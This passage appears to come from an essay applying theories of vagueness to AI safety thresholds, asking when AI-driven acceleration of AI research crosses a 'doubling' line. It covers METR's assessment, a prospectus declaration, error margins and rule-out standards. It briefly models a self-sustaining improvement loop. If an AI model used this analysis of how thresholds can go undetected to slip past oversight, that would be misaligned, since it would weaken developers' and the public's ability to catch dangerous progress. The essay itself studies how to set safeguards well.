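In the roughly two months between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the old pace would have added about 2.3 points and a doubled pace about 4.5. The score rose by 2.4, which fits Anthropic's conclusion in June that progress had returned to its earlier rate. But the errors in the scores were too large to rule out a doubled pace. Over six months, the old pace would add about 7 points and a doubled pace about 14. That difference of about 7 points is larger than the error in comparing two such scores, which is about 5 points if their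 errors are independent.

Unreleased models extend the series by roughly that much. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the August Risk Report had already disclosed one more capable than Mythos 5. The Indian Express lists three such models from METR's assessment. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

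thezvi had considered the single jump a valid reading of the public models, but argues that the internal ones rule it out. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in the system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9. If progress had returned to its old pace after one jump, later models should eventually have pulled the estimate down, because they would spread the jump over a longer period. METR was more cautious, and according to Brinsa it found only that the newer models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. This seems right, since 1.7 and 1.9 are both well inside the interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

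Unreleased models are also a problem for model-by-model review. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so an unreleased model may help build its successors for months without one. The steps between models look larger from outside the company, where people may see only every second or third model. Someone who judges the series by its releases could mistake gradual progress for a jump, and would learn about that progress late.

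### Three versions of a prospectus

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed the first version of its prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Zinner compared how the three versions dealt with acceleration. (The article lists a bot as co-author, but it quotes and links to each filing.)

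In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might fail to recognise a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred". A week later it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. In the same version, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic kept the admission about the past but deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. It declared the threshold met, based on expected models and overall progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models", and said it was still assessing the data and evaluating the implications.

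The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, does not contradict this. Anthropic thought that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff, and the new determination is consistent with that view. The pace route lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes. In the ten-per-cent series, a developer at the seventh release would measure a factor of 1.95. If it expected the next release to continue the trend, it could truthfully report that it expected a doubling but had not yet observed one. Under an "observe or expect" threshold, it would then have met the threshold before it had a model that reached a doubling.

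These two statements are about different things, so they are not a case of the sorites paradox, which derives a contradiction from premises about the same thing. But they show how little readers can learn about the series from a verdict on the newest model. Anyone who read only the system card on 9 November would have learned that Anthropic's most recent model had not met the threshold, and could not have guessed what the company would declare a day later.

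A threshold that counts expectations also needs a limit on how far ahead the developer looks. Someone who knew at release 0 that the ten-per-cent series would continue could already have expected a doubling by release 8. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Outsiders could not find the forecasts in METR's assessment either, because Anthropic had redacted them.

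As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The determination's appearance in a prospectus may be significant, because investors can sue a company that leaves important risks out of such a document. Anthropic therefore had a reason to declare a doubtful threshold met there that it did not have when it wrote a system card. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. Anthropic also said in the Mythos 5.2 card that it planned to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration.

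### Whether the crossing went unnoticed

Anthropic's admission in the prospectus that it had recognised a significant acceleration only in retrospect is the best direct evidence for the sorites worry. METR dates the change of slope to October 2025. Anthropic accepted in April 2026 that progress had accelerated, but decided in June that the pace had returned to its earlier rate. In August it told the public only that the factor was below 2. Each judgment was defensible when Anthropic made it, but together they left outsiders with too low an estimate for most of a year.

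Anthropic's admission shows that its instruments were slow to detect the acceleration, but not that it had already crossed the threshold without knowing. A factor of 1.3 is a significant acceleration, but well short of a doubling. The threshold is also about acceleration from AI, and Anthropic and METR think other causes played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

The declaration of 10 November is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, in which reviewers keep saying "not met" forever because no model differs enough from the last. Anthropic did eventually say "met", while most of the researchers with access to the evidence still doubted that it had crossed the line in July. Anthropic also did not act like a company that wanted to avoid finding out. It had invited METR to investigate earlier in the year because it anticipated further acceleration.

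The per-model reviews were still finding the threshold "not met" on 9 November, so they did not produce this result. Anthropic could reach a different verdict because its policy also allowed a determination based on the pace of the whole series, including forecasts. A developer that only asked whether its latest model could replace its researchers would have had nothing to declare. It is also unclear how much METR's assessment influenced the timing. Anthropic made the determination five days after METR published, but it had warned three days before that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and it had METR's draft findings while deciding what to redact.

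How late the declaration was depends on when AI crossed the threshold. If it crossed by 15 July, Anthropic took at least 118 days to declare it and finished training Models 3 and 4 in that time. At twice the old pace, those four months would have produced roughly eight months' worth of progress, so a delay does more harm when the threshold matters most. If AI had still not doubled the pace by November, as a strict reading of METR's central figures suggests, the declaration was early.

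## The epistemicist answer: a sharp line nobody can locate

Whether Anthropic declared its threshold met too early or too late depends on when AI crossed it, if there was such a moment. Epistemicists believe there always is one. They think a vague word has a sharp boundary, and that a borderline case seems to have no answer only because nobody can know it. In *Vagueness*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson (1994) argued that a heap stops being a heap when it loses some particular grain, and that we cannot know which. Sorensen (2001) accepts that there is a tallest short giraffe and that Buddha became fat in one second.

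If epistemicists are right, some release is the first to cross even a threshold as vague as Google's "substantially accelerating". One conditional in the small-steps argument is then false, as in the ten-per-cent series, but no measurement would reveal which one.

The main attraction of this view is that it keeps ordinary logic. Every statement, including "release 7 is below the threshold", is true or false, and all the usual rules of inference hold. The drawback is the sharp boundary, which an argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* makes easier to accept. Suppose someone bets, for each of releases 1 to 20, that it is not the first to cross. She must lose one of these bets, because the series does cross the threshold, even if nobody can tell which bet she lost. If all twenty releases seem equally likely, each has a 5 per cent chance of being the first. Rounding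 all twenty chances down to zero would imply that the series never crosses, even though it is natural to round down any one of them.

### Why nobody can find it

Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, argued that epistemicists must make sharp cutoffs believable and explain why we cannot locate them. Williamson addresses the first task by arguing that a word's meaning depends on how people use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people's dispositions to apply or withhold the word together determine a boundary, but nobody can know all those dispositions or how they combine. He compares the boundary to long-term weather, which is unpredictable because tiny disturbances can have large effects.

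His answer to the second task is the margin-for-error principle, under which someone who knows a thing could not easily have been wrong about it. Suppose release 7 is the last one below the line, and a reviewer correctly says that it is below. If people had used "substantially" very slightly more generously, release 7 would have been over the line, and she would probably still have said it was below. She was therefore right by luck and did not know that release 7 was below the line.

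For a series of small steps, the principle adds knowledge to the first half of the tolerance premise: if someone *knows* that release *n* is below the line, then release *n* + 1 is below the line.

Williamson contends that only the tolerance premise leads to a paradox, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sorites Paradox*. If someone knows that release 0 is below the line, the margin principle implies that release 1 is below it too. To conclude the same about release 2, they would have to know that release 1 is below the line, and that knowledge doesn't follow from the principle. The principle may also explain why the tolerance premise is so tempting, since the premise never fails at a release that anyone knows to be below the line.

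### A margin below the threshold

A developer can apply this by claiming to be below the line only when the estimate is below it by more than the margin.

Anthropic's policy contains a precise number, but "aggregate capabilities" and "significant" AI contributions are vague, so using these words slightly differently would slightly shift the point at which the doubling occurs on any given index. Suppose the line really falls at 2 in the ten-per-cent series, and small differences in use could move it by up to a factor of 1.2 either way, to between 1.67 and 2.4. The developer should then claim to be below the line only if its estimate is below 2/1.2, or 1.67. Release 5 passes at 1.61, but release 6, at 1.77, triggers the safeguards two releases before the true crossing.

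The margin also applies above the line. The developer cannot know that it has crossed the line until the factor exceeds 2.4, which happens at release 10. At releases 6 to 9, it cannot know which side it is on, although two are below the line and two are above it.

Nobody can derive the 20 per cent margin from the way people talk, so the developer has to choose a figure. With a 10 per cent margin, the limit would be 1.82 and the rule would trigger at release 7; with a 30 per cent margin, the limit would be 1.54 and the rule would trigger at release 5. The developer also has to know roughly where the line is. That is plausible for a "doubling" but much less so for "substantially accelerating", where people might disagree about whether the line is nearer to 1.2 or to 3. A developer with a purely vague threshold would need to agree on a number before it could apply the rule.

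### Knowing that one knows

The developer knows that release 5 is below the line. A cautious board might ask whether the developer also knows that it knows this. Requiring this second level of knowledge sounds reasonable but has a surprising drawback.

The developer's knowledge also has a boundary, here at 1.67, and the developer can be wrong about where that boundary is too. If the same margin applies again, the developer knows that it knows only below 1.67/1.2, or 1.39. At release 4, which is at 1.46, the developer knows but doesn't know that it knows. Each further level of knowing divides the limit by 1.2 again.

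| What the developer must know | Limit | First release to trigger |
|---|---|---|
| That it is below the line | 1.67 | 6 (1.77) |
| That it knows this | 1.39 | 4 (1.46) |
| That it knows that it knows this | 1.16 | 2 (1.21) |
| One level more | 0.96 | 0 (1.00) |

By the fourth level, the developer cannot clear release 0, which did nothing to speed up AI research.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* sets out Williamson's argument that someone can know a thing without being in a position to know that she knows it. A woman is freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and is hot by noon, and she thinks all morning about how cold she feels. Suppose she knows that she feels cold whenever she does. Her feelings change too little in a millisecond for her to notice, so she can know at one moment that she feels cold only if she still feels cold a millisecond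 later. She would then know it at that later moment too, and so on until noon, when she would still feel cold. But she is hot by noon, so at some moment she must have felt cold without being able to know it. People can also gain or lose knowledge gradually, so a parallel argument applies to knowing something.

Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh challenge this with a case in which someone drinks pure water beside a lottery winner who would have poisoned it if she had lost. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure, even though he could very easily have been wrong. Cohen (2023) objects in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle* that margin principles describe what someone learns from one inexact observation, not everything the person knows. If Cohen is right, a developer with several independent sources of evidence might not lose a full margin at every level.

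A safety framework works better with a single margin. If the board suspects that 20 per cent is too small, it can choose 30 per cent, and everyone can see the downsides of that choice. Repeatedly asking "but are you sure?" has a similar effect to widening the margin, but nobody decides how much caution is enough.

### What better tests can shrink

A sentence can be true in one case and false in another because the facts differ or because its words differ in meaning. Williamson's example in his *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* is "Jack is bald". Jack might have more hair in the second case. Or he might have the same hair in both, but people use "bald" slightly differently, so the standard for baldness is a little more demanding in the second. Williamson attributes our ignorance of borderline cases to differences in meaning.

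Measurement error concerns the facts and vagueness concerns the words, so the margin for vagueness must be added to the margin for measurement error. In the ten-per-cent series, readings could be off by 15 per cent either way. To allow for both, a reading has to be below 0.85 × 1.67, or about 1.42. The safeguards could then begin as early as release 3 and would begin by release 6. With perfect measurement, they would always begin at release 6. Waiting until release 7 would still be unsafe, because better measurement doesn't reduce the margin for vagueness.

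METR's estimates for Anthropic contain something like both margins. More data would reduce the noise in the models' scores, but might not settle which scale to use. Williamson has in mind shifts in meaning too small for speakers to notice, whereas a statistician can easily tell the scales apart. But uncertainty about the scale has the same practical effect, since a developer can't remove it by running the tests again.

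Anthropic could shrink this second margin by rewriting the threshold, for example to name one index and one scale, but this would set a new line without locating the old one.

### The burden of ruling out a crossing

A developer may know that its model is below the line, know that it is above, or not know. If the developer's framework has only two verdicts, someone has to decide which one applies when the developer doesn't know.

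Under a "rule out" standard, the safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model is below the line. Under the opposite standard, the verdict is "not met" until the evidence shows that the model has crossed it. With a 20 per cent margin, the first standard triggers at release 6 and the second at release 10, when AI research is 1.46 times as fast as it was at release 6. The line is in the same place under both standards, but the choice of standard affects which mistakes the developer is more likely to make.

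A trigger under the first standard doesn't mean that the model has crossed the line, and at release 6 it hasn't. A developer that announces "we can no longer rule it out" should therefore not lose credibility if later evidence shows that the model was still below the line, though the developer may have adopted safeguards before it needed them. At OpenAI's Critical level, where development halts, acting too early could be a very serious loss.

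Anthropic's threshold is closer to the second standard, because it is met when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, not when Anthropic merely can't rule one out. A rule-out standard would have changed the outcome in 2026, because METR thought it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July and so had not ruled it out.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", in a line Zinner quotes. That judgment might also have counted as a trigger, depending on how uncertain it was. According to thezvi, the September system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Although 1.5 is below 1.67, that estimate does not rule out 2.

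The choice of standard matters most when tests saturate, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Suppose a test cannot measure acceleration factors above 1.5. It gives the correct value for release 4 but only "at least 1.5" from release 5 onwards, so it cannot distinguish release 5 from release 20. Release 5 then triggers the safeguards under the rule-out standard, one release earlier than it would with a better test, while under the opposite standard this test could never trigger them.

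The developer therefore has a reason to build harder tests if it must rule out a crossing, and to tolerate saturated ones if it need not. When Opus 4.6 saturated most of Anthropic's tests, the company relied on a staff survey instead. A rule-out standard would allow this substitution only if some possible survey result would have counted as failing to rule out the crossing.

3:16 AM's *Why Williamson’s Account of Anti-Luminosity Has Important Implications For Educational Assessment* argues that many assessment systems assume that whenever a student meets a standard, someone can know it. A safety framework that waits for proof that a model has crossed a threshold relies on the same assumption.

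### Whether use could fix a sharp line

Many philosophers find it unbelievable that our use of "heap" could pick out one exact number of grains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the sorites suggests that epistemicism may feel like a "just so" story, because an unknowable function of unknowable patterns of use is supposed to fix an unknowable boundary. The objection seems even stronger for safety thresholds, because millions of people have used "heap" for centuries, while few have ever had to decide whether AI progress was "substantially accelerating".

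Williamson replies that a boundary can exist without speakers choosing it. He thinks a statement is false if nothing makes it true. This would settle the doubtful cases, but it is awkward for safety because the outcome would depend on which phrase the developer happened to write down. If nothing makes it true that release 7 meets the threshold, then release 7 does not meet it. Had the developer asked instead whether progress was "acceptably slow", the same reasoning could have implied that it was not, which would put release 7 on the dangerous side.

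*The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* also argues that Williamson's account explains too little, because it offers no plausible explanation of our ignorance throughout a borderline area or of deliberate approximations such as "roughly six feet tall". Google's "approximately comparable" costs are a deliberate approximation. And if the only obstacle to knowledge is a shift in meaning too small to notice, the margin might be only 3 per cent. That would explain why nobody can classify release 7, at 1.95, but not why people hesitate over release 6.

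Some critics accept the sharp line but reject Williamson's explanation of why we can't locate it. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, mostly assume that sharp cutoffs exist but find his explanation unsatisfactory. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that margin principles do not govern all inexact knowledge. Sorensen thinks we can't know the answer in a borderline case because nothing in the world makes it true. Williamson (2007), in *Knowledge within the margin for error*, rejects both Sorensen's criticism and this alternative.

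Delia Graff Fara's version would be the worst for a safety reviewer. She holds that the boundary moves with the speaker's interests, so it is never between the two cases the speaker is considering. A reviewer who compared each release with the last would then never find the boundary.

These objections weaken epistemicism more than they weaken the policy rule. The rule requires only a range in which nobody can justify claiming that a model is below the line. A developer can keep a margin for that range whether or not it contains a hidden boundary.

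### More testing or a decision

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) criticise the influence of epistemicist thinking on AI safety. They take epistemicism to imply that more information may help reveal a boundary, and connect it with attempts to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They distinguish uncertainty about a standard, which a system could in principle reduce by learning, from indeterminacy, where no prior standard or consensus exists. They argue that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve indeterminacy, so developers have to deliberate with the people their systems affect.

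Their argument points to a practical danger. A company that believes a correct answer exists may order more tests whenever the results are unclear, while it keeps building models. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic produced a great deal of evidence, but well-informed people still disagreed about whether AI had crossed the threshold.

This account is somewhat unfair to Williamson, who thinks the boundary is unknowable and so gives no reason to keep looking for it. A rule-out standard also removes most of the danger, because the safeguards are already in place while testing continues.

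Giving up on a borderline case too early is also a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relative borderline cases, which one method cannot settle but another might, from absolute ones, which no method could settle. For example, detectives sometimes could not tell which of two identical twins had committed a murder until they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. A developer can check which kind of case it has by asking, before the next test, what result would change its verdict. If no result would, more testing is unlikely to help.

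Dobbe and colleagues have a stronger argument about the size of the margin. A larger margin protects the public but costs the company money. No experiment can determine the right balance, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to the company alone.

### A turning point that does not depend on words

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hartry Field thinks it makes no sense to fear having become old a moment ago. But it does make sense to fear that the latest AI model has just started a process nobody can stop, perhaps because that fear is about an event rather than about whether a word applies.

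Suppose each gain in the pace of AI research improves the next generation of models, which then produces a further gain *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.5, a first gain of 10 percentage points leads to further gains of 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 20 points. If *r* is 0.9, the total approaches 100 points. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, although *r* would change over time, for instance as computing power ran short. The line at *r* = 1 is sharp however anyone uses the word "substantially", like the line between a nuclear chain reaction that dies out and one that sustains itself.

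A developer could easily cross this line without noticing. If one model generation gains 10 points, the next gains 9.8 when *r* is 0.98 and 10.2 when *r* is 1.02, a difference nobody could detect. Fifty generations later, the gain per generation would be about 3.6 points in the first case and 27 in the second.

In this case the epistemicist picture is right, and the explanation is ordinary. The line exists, but its location is unknown because *r* is hard to measure, so better data would help. The line need not coincide with a doubling of the pace of research. AI could double the pace while *r* was still well below 1, or *r* could pass 1 before the pace had doubled. Anthropic's requirement that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration comes closer to describing this line than the factor of 2 does. With a 20 per cent margin, a developer would have to show that *r* was below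 0.83. At that value, a gain of 10 points would eventually grow to about 60 and stop.

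## The supervaluationist answer: several acceptable readings of one line

Supervaluationists keep ordinary logic, as epistemicists do, but they don't think a vague threshold has a hidden boundary. They think nobody can locate one because people have never given the words enough meaning to fix it. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, makes up a word to illustrate this. Every number above 15 is "nice", every number below 13 is not, and that is the whole definition. Research can't settle whether 14 is nice, because the definition leaves it open.

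A single cutoff can complete the definition in four ways, since the smallest nice number could be 13, 14, 15 or 16. Each is an admissible reading, meaning it makes the word precise without changing any case the definition already settles. On Fine's account, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible reading, and false if it is false on every one. "20 is nice" is therefore true, while "14 is nice" is neither true nor false, because it is true on two readings and false on the other two. Dinis attributes the same account of truth to Rosanna Keefe, who defended supervaluationism in a 2000 book.

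"Some number is the smallest nice one" is also true, since it is true on all four readings. But no claim that names the number is true, because "13 is the smallest nice number" holds on only one reading, as does each of the matching claims about 14, 15 and 16. Supervaluationists explain the sorites in the same way. On every admissible reading of "heap", a single grain makes the difference between a heap and a non-heap, so the tolerance premise is false. But the grain differs from one reading to the next, and Fine thinks this is partly why people are tempted to accept the premise.

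Admissible readings also have to respect how words are related and how cases compare. Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no admissible reading lets the two colours overlap. *Supervaluationism and Classical Logic* (2011) points out that a reading on which one infant counts as a baby must also count a younger infant as a baby. If research is faster at release 9 than at release 8, any reading that puts release 8 past a threshold for research speed must also put release 9 past it.

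### Three ways to credit AI

Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once AI has doubled the pace of research, and everyone knows the exact acceleration factor at each release in the ten-per-cent series. Reviewers could still disagree about how much of the gain is due to AI, because each extra experiment that Anthropic's researchers now run with AI's help needs both a person's idea and an AI system's labour.

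On one reading, AI therefore gets credit for 100 per cent of the gain, because none of it would exist without AI. Another reading splits the credit equally. A third gives AI 80 per cent, perhaps because it did the coding and analysis but did not choose the experiment. (These shares are illustrative and don't come from any developer's framework.)

If AI gets a share *s* of the gain, the acceleration attributable to AI after *n* releases is

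1 + *s*(1.1ⁿ − 1).

This reaches 2 when the overall factor reaches 1 + 1/*s*, which is 2 on the 100 per cent reading, 2.25 on the 80 per cent reading and 3 on the 50 per cent reading.

| Release | Overall factor | AI credited with 100% | With 80% | With 50% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.47 | Below on every reading |
| 8 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.57 | Borderline |
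| 9 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.09 | 1.68 | Borderline |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.59 | 2.27 | 1.80 | Borderline |
| 11 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 2.48 | 1.93 | Borderline |
| 12 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.07 | Above on every reading |

The first release to cross the threshold is 8, 9 or 12, depending on the reading. On every reading, releases 1 to 7 are below the threshold and releases from 12 onward are above it. Releases 8 to 11 are borderline.

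"Some release is the first to cross" is therefore true, but "release 8 is the first to cross" is neither true nor false, and the same goes for releases 9 and 12. The twenty conditionals in the small-steps argument work similarly. "If release 7 is below the threshold, so is release 8" fails on the 100 per cent reading but holds on the other two, so it is neither true nor false. The conditionals that lead to releases 9 and 12 have the same status, and the other seventeen are true. The claim that all twenty hold is therefore false, even though no single conditional is false.

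A reviewer at release 9 can correctly conclude that AI has not definitely doubled the pace, but should not report this as "not met", which is false on two of the three readings. Ordinary logic seems to permit this mistake. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, describes the more popular supervaluationist test, which counts an argument as valid if, whenever its premises are true on every reading, its conclusion is too. By this test, "met" implies "definitely met". Normally, when one claim implies another, denying the second implies denying the first, so "not definitely met" would imply "not met". Release 9 is a counterexample. According to Dinis, Keefe accepts that such reversals can fail once "definitely" enters the language. Critics see this as a departure from the classical logic that supervaluationism was supposed to preserve.

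### When to act

The developer could introduce the safeguards as soon as any reading is met, which would be at release 8. It would then not be late on any of the three readings, but it would be one release early on the 80 per cent reading and four early on the 50 per cent reading. Someone who preferred the 50 per cent reading would regard releases 8 to 11 as four false alarms. If the safeguard were a halt to development, like the one at OpenAI's Critical level, even one false alarm would be very expensive.

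If the developer waits until all three readings are met, it acts at release 12. This avoids false alarms on every reading, but it is three releases late on the 80 per cent reading and four releases late on the 100 per cent reading. By release 12, research is 1.46 times as fast as at release 8.

The developer could also have lighter duties in the borderline zone. From release 8 to release 11, it might have to get an outside review of every new internal model, keep fuller logs and delay any wider internal use until the review is finished. The full safeguards would begin at release 12. This limits the burden of a false alarm, but the full safeguards start as late as they would if the developer waited for every reading to agree, and the lighter duties may not be enough until then.

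A developer can use different rules for different safeguards. For measures that take little effort and can be reversed, it seems best to act if the model meets the threshold on any acceptable reading, since a false alarm does little harm. Anthropic did something similar when it wrote a risk report for Opus 4.6 without first deciding that the model had met the threshold. A halt should probably require more agreement between readings, provided that lighter duties already apply.

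Acting when a model crosses the line on any acceptable reading resembles keeping a margin below the threshold, but the developer sets the margin by listing readings instead of choosing a percentage directly. That makes the choice easier to criticise, because an outsider can ask why a particular reading is or isn't on the list.

### Disagreements about readings and uncertainty about facts

If a disagreement would continue even if both sides knew everything about the models and the research, they are reading the threshold differently. Otherwise, at least one side is missing some facts.

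The published estimates of Anthropic's acceleration contain both kinds of uncertainty. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects noise in the models' scores, which is uncertainty about facts. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 depends partly on facts and partly on which scale of progress the word "capabilities" refers to.

The choice of measure also matters outside Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics. If all four are admissible measures of progress, the evidence is too weak to conclude that progress has accelerated on every reading. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models were a research advance, so a speed-up that followed their introduction does not by itself show that AI was automating research.

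METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's speed-up is harder to classify. If the figure means how much of the speed-up would disappear without AI, better evidence could correct it. But if it means how to divide credit fairly for joint work, people could know exactly what happened and still choose different percentages. Missing evidence and disagreement over credit could both explain why Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, that AI was speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

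It may also matter when each cause acted. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains METR's findings by noting that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it lasted. Suppose that people started it and AI now sustains it. Two reviewers could agree on this history but read "attributable" differently. One might attribute the speed-up to the people, because it would not have begun without them, and the other might attribute it to AI, because it would stop without AI.

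Under the three illustrative readings taken together, the threshold is clearly not met if the overall factor is below 2, clearly met if it is at least 3, and borderline in between. METR's best estimate for October was about 2, at the lower edge of the borderline zone, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. So even if everyone agrees on the list of readings, uncertainty about the facts leaves all three verdicts possible.

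Suppose that a developer gives a 50 per cent chance to a factor below 2, 40 per cent to one between 2 and 3, and 10 per cent to one of 3 or more. If its rule is to act when any acceptable reading is met, there is a 50 per cent chance that the rule already requires safeguards. If its rule is to wait until all of them are met, the chance is 10 per cent. There is a 40 per cent chance that the case is borderline. If it is, more measurement could show that, but could not make the case clear.

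### Why a forecast is not truth on every reading

Anthropic based its November declaration partly on a forecast, as its policy allows, so the declaration need not mean that AI had met the threshold on every reading.

In the ten-per-cent series, a developer at release 7 that expects the trend to continue for one more release expects a doubling on only one reading, but on all three if it expects the trend to continue for five more. Looking further ahead therefore makes the choice of reading matter less and the accuracy of the forecast matter more. If growth slowed to 5 per cent per release after release 7, the factor at release 12 would be only about 2.49 and still borderline.

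Recent forecasts of acceleration have not been very reliable. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

A forecast can count as predicting a doubling on every admissible reading of its words and still be wrong. "Research will be ten times as fast next year" is such a forecast on any reasonable reading, but that is no reason to believe it. However, a mistaken forecast would not necessarily make the declaration false. If Anthropic expected a doubling in November, it met that part of its threshold even if the doubling never happens.

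"Expect" is also vague. It might mean that a doubling is more likely than not, or that Anthropic would be surprised if it didn't happen, and it might cover the next model or the next several. Anthropic's filing doesn't settle these questions, so outsiders can't tell whether the company met its threshold on every reading of "expect" or only on some.

### Who decides which readings count

Dinis notes that supervaluationists say little about what makes a reading acceptable, apart from requiring it to respect the connections between words. That omission may not matter much in a theory of language, but in a safety framework the choice of acceptable readings determines when the safeguards begin.

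Adding a reading can never delay a developer that acts once any reading is met, or speed up one that waits for all of them. A developer that waits for all readings can therefore gain time by finding another strict reading. The worked example measured AI's contribution against the old pace of research, but another reading could compare the current pace with the pace expected without AI, as Anthropic's policy does. If AI accounted for half of the gain, that comparison would never show a doubling. Even at release 20, with research 6.7 times as fast as at the start, the pace would be only about 1.74 times what it would have been without AI. If this reading were admissible, a developer that waited for every reading would never act.

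Reviewers should therefore settle the list of admissible readings before they see the results, and the developer should not settle it alone. Neither requirement follows from supervaluationism, which only explains what is true once the admissible readings have been chosen.

The list of acceptable readings may itself be vague. If giving AI half the credit is acceptable, it is hard to see why 49 per cent would not be, or 48 per cent. Continuing this way down to 1 per cent would postpone agreement between all the readings until release 49. This problem is higher-order vagueness, in which it is unclear whether a case is borderline. In Fine's example, Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man, and James, who has slightly fewer hairs, might be a borderline case of a borderline case.

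Suppose it is unclear whether a share between 40 and 50 per cent is admissible in the ten-per-cent series. A 45 per cent share would put the first crossing at release 13, and a 40 per cent share would put it at release 14. Releases 12 and 13 are then neither clearly borderline nor clearly over the threshold, and a developer that waits until the threshold is crossed on all admissible readings doesn't know when to act.

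The lower edge of the zone is firmer, because AI can't account for more than the whole gain. (It could account for more than 100 per cent of the net gain if something else had slowed research down.) So if the share is the only vague part, the safeguards still begin at release 8 for a developer that acts on any reading, however many smaller shares someone adds to the list. This is a good reason to prefer acting on any reading when the safeguard is affordable. Other vague terms, such as "capabilities", could still move the lower edge.

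Fine considers treating every doubtful borderline case as clearly borderline, which would give the zone a definite edge. He doesn't think this solves everything, and he suspects that people have no intuitions beyond two or three levels of vagueness. But a framework could use this approach at the lower edge, where extra caution brings safeguards forward, though at the upper edge it would delay them.

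### A crossing without a release

Another common objection is that if no particular release is the first to cross, the claim that some release is the first seems either false or a disguised version of epistemicism. Dinis reports that Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore think supervaluationism violates people's intuitive understanding of "some" and "or". Someone who agrees that some release is the first to cross naturally expects "which release?" to have an answer, even if nobody knows it.

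The claim also gives a reviewer at release 9 nothing to act on, since she can't conclude that her release was the first to cross the line or that it wasn't. But it does rule out an endless run of "not met" verdicts. Every reading puts the first crossing somewhere from release 8 to release 12, so reviewers must have said "met" by release 12. An outsider could hold the developer to that deadline without choosing a reading.

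Fine later proposed a different theory, in which vagueness concerns a whole range of cases rather than a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his 2020 work as a challenge to the logical possibility of a borderline case. If he is right, reviewers can't treat "borderline" as a property that release 9 has independently of the rest of the series. Such a theory might suit a threshold about the pace of progress, since nobody can judge the pace from one release.

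### Degrees of truth and changing contexts

Degree theorists replace "neither true nor false" with a scale from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Suppose that "this release is below the threshold" falls from 1 to 0 in five equal steps between release 7 and release 12. On a common version of the theory, a conditional falls short of 1 by as much as its second half is less true than its first, so each of the five conditionals linking one release to the next is 0.8 true. People accept them because they are nearly true, but the small losses add up over the series. This would suit safeguards that grow stronger by degrees. It is less clear where the degrees come from. They can't come from counting readings, because the result depends on which readings are included. Release 9 is above the threshold on two of the three illustrative readings, but on only two of five if someone adds shares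 of 60 and 70 per cent. Fine also objects that degrees don't capture how words are related. If "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each half true, "the blob is pink and pink" should be half true and "the blob is pink and red" should be false, so the truth of the parts can't determine the truth of the whole.

Contextualists think the boundary of a vague word moves with the situation in which people use it. Delia Graff Fara, in *Shifting Sands* (published as Graff 2000), gives the example of "enough grains of coffee for Smith's purposes". If Smith just wants a cup of coffee to wake him up, one grain makes no difference and the sorites argument can begin. If he needed a certain number of grains to win a bet, a single grain could matter. A threshold's purpose might narrow its meaning in the same way. Someone who wants to prevent the theft of a model could reasonably call a speed-up "substantial"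 sooner than someone who is only describing the year's progress. But a company's interests also change, for example when a competitor releases a stronger model, and a boundary that moved with them would protect the public least when the company was most eager to continue.

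## Drawing the line by stipulation

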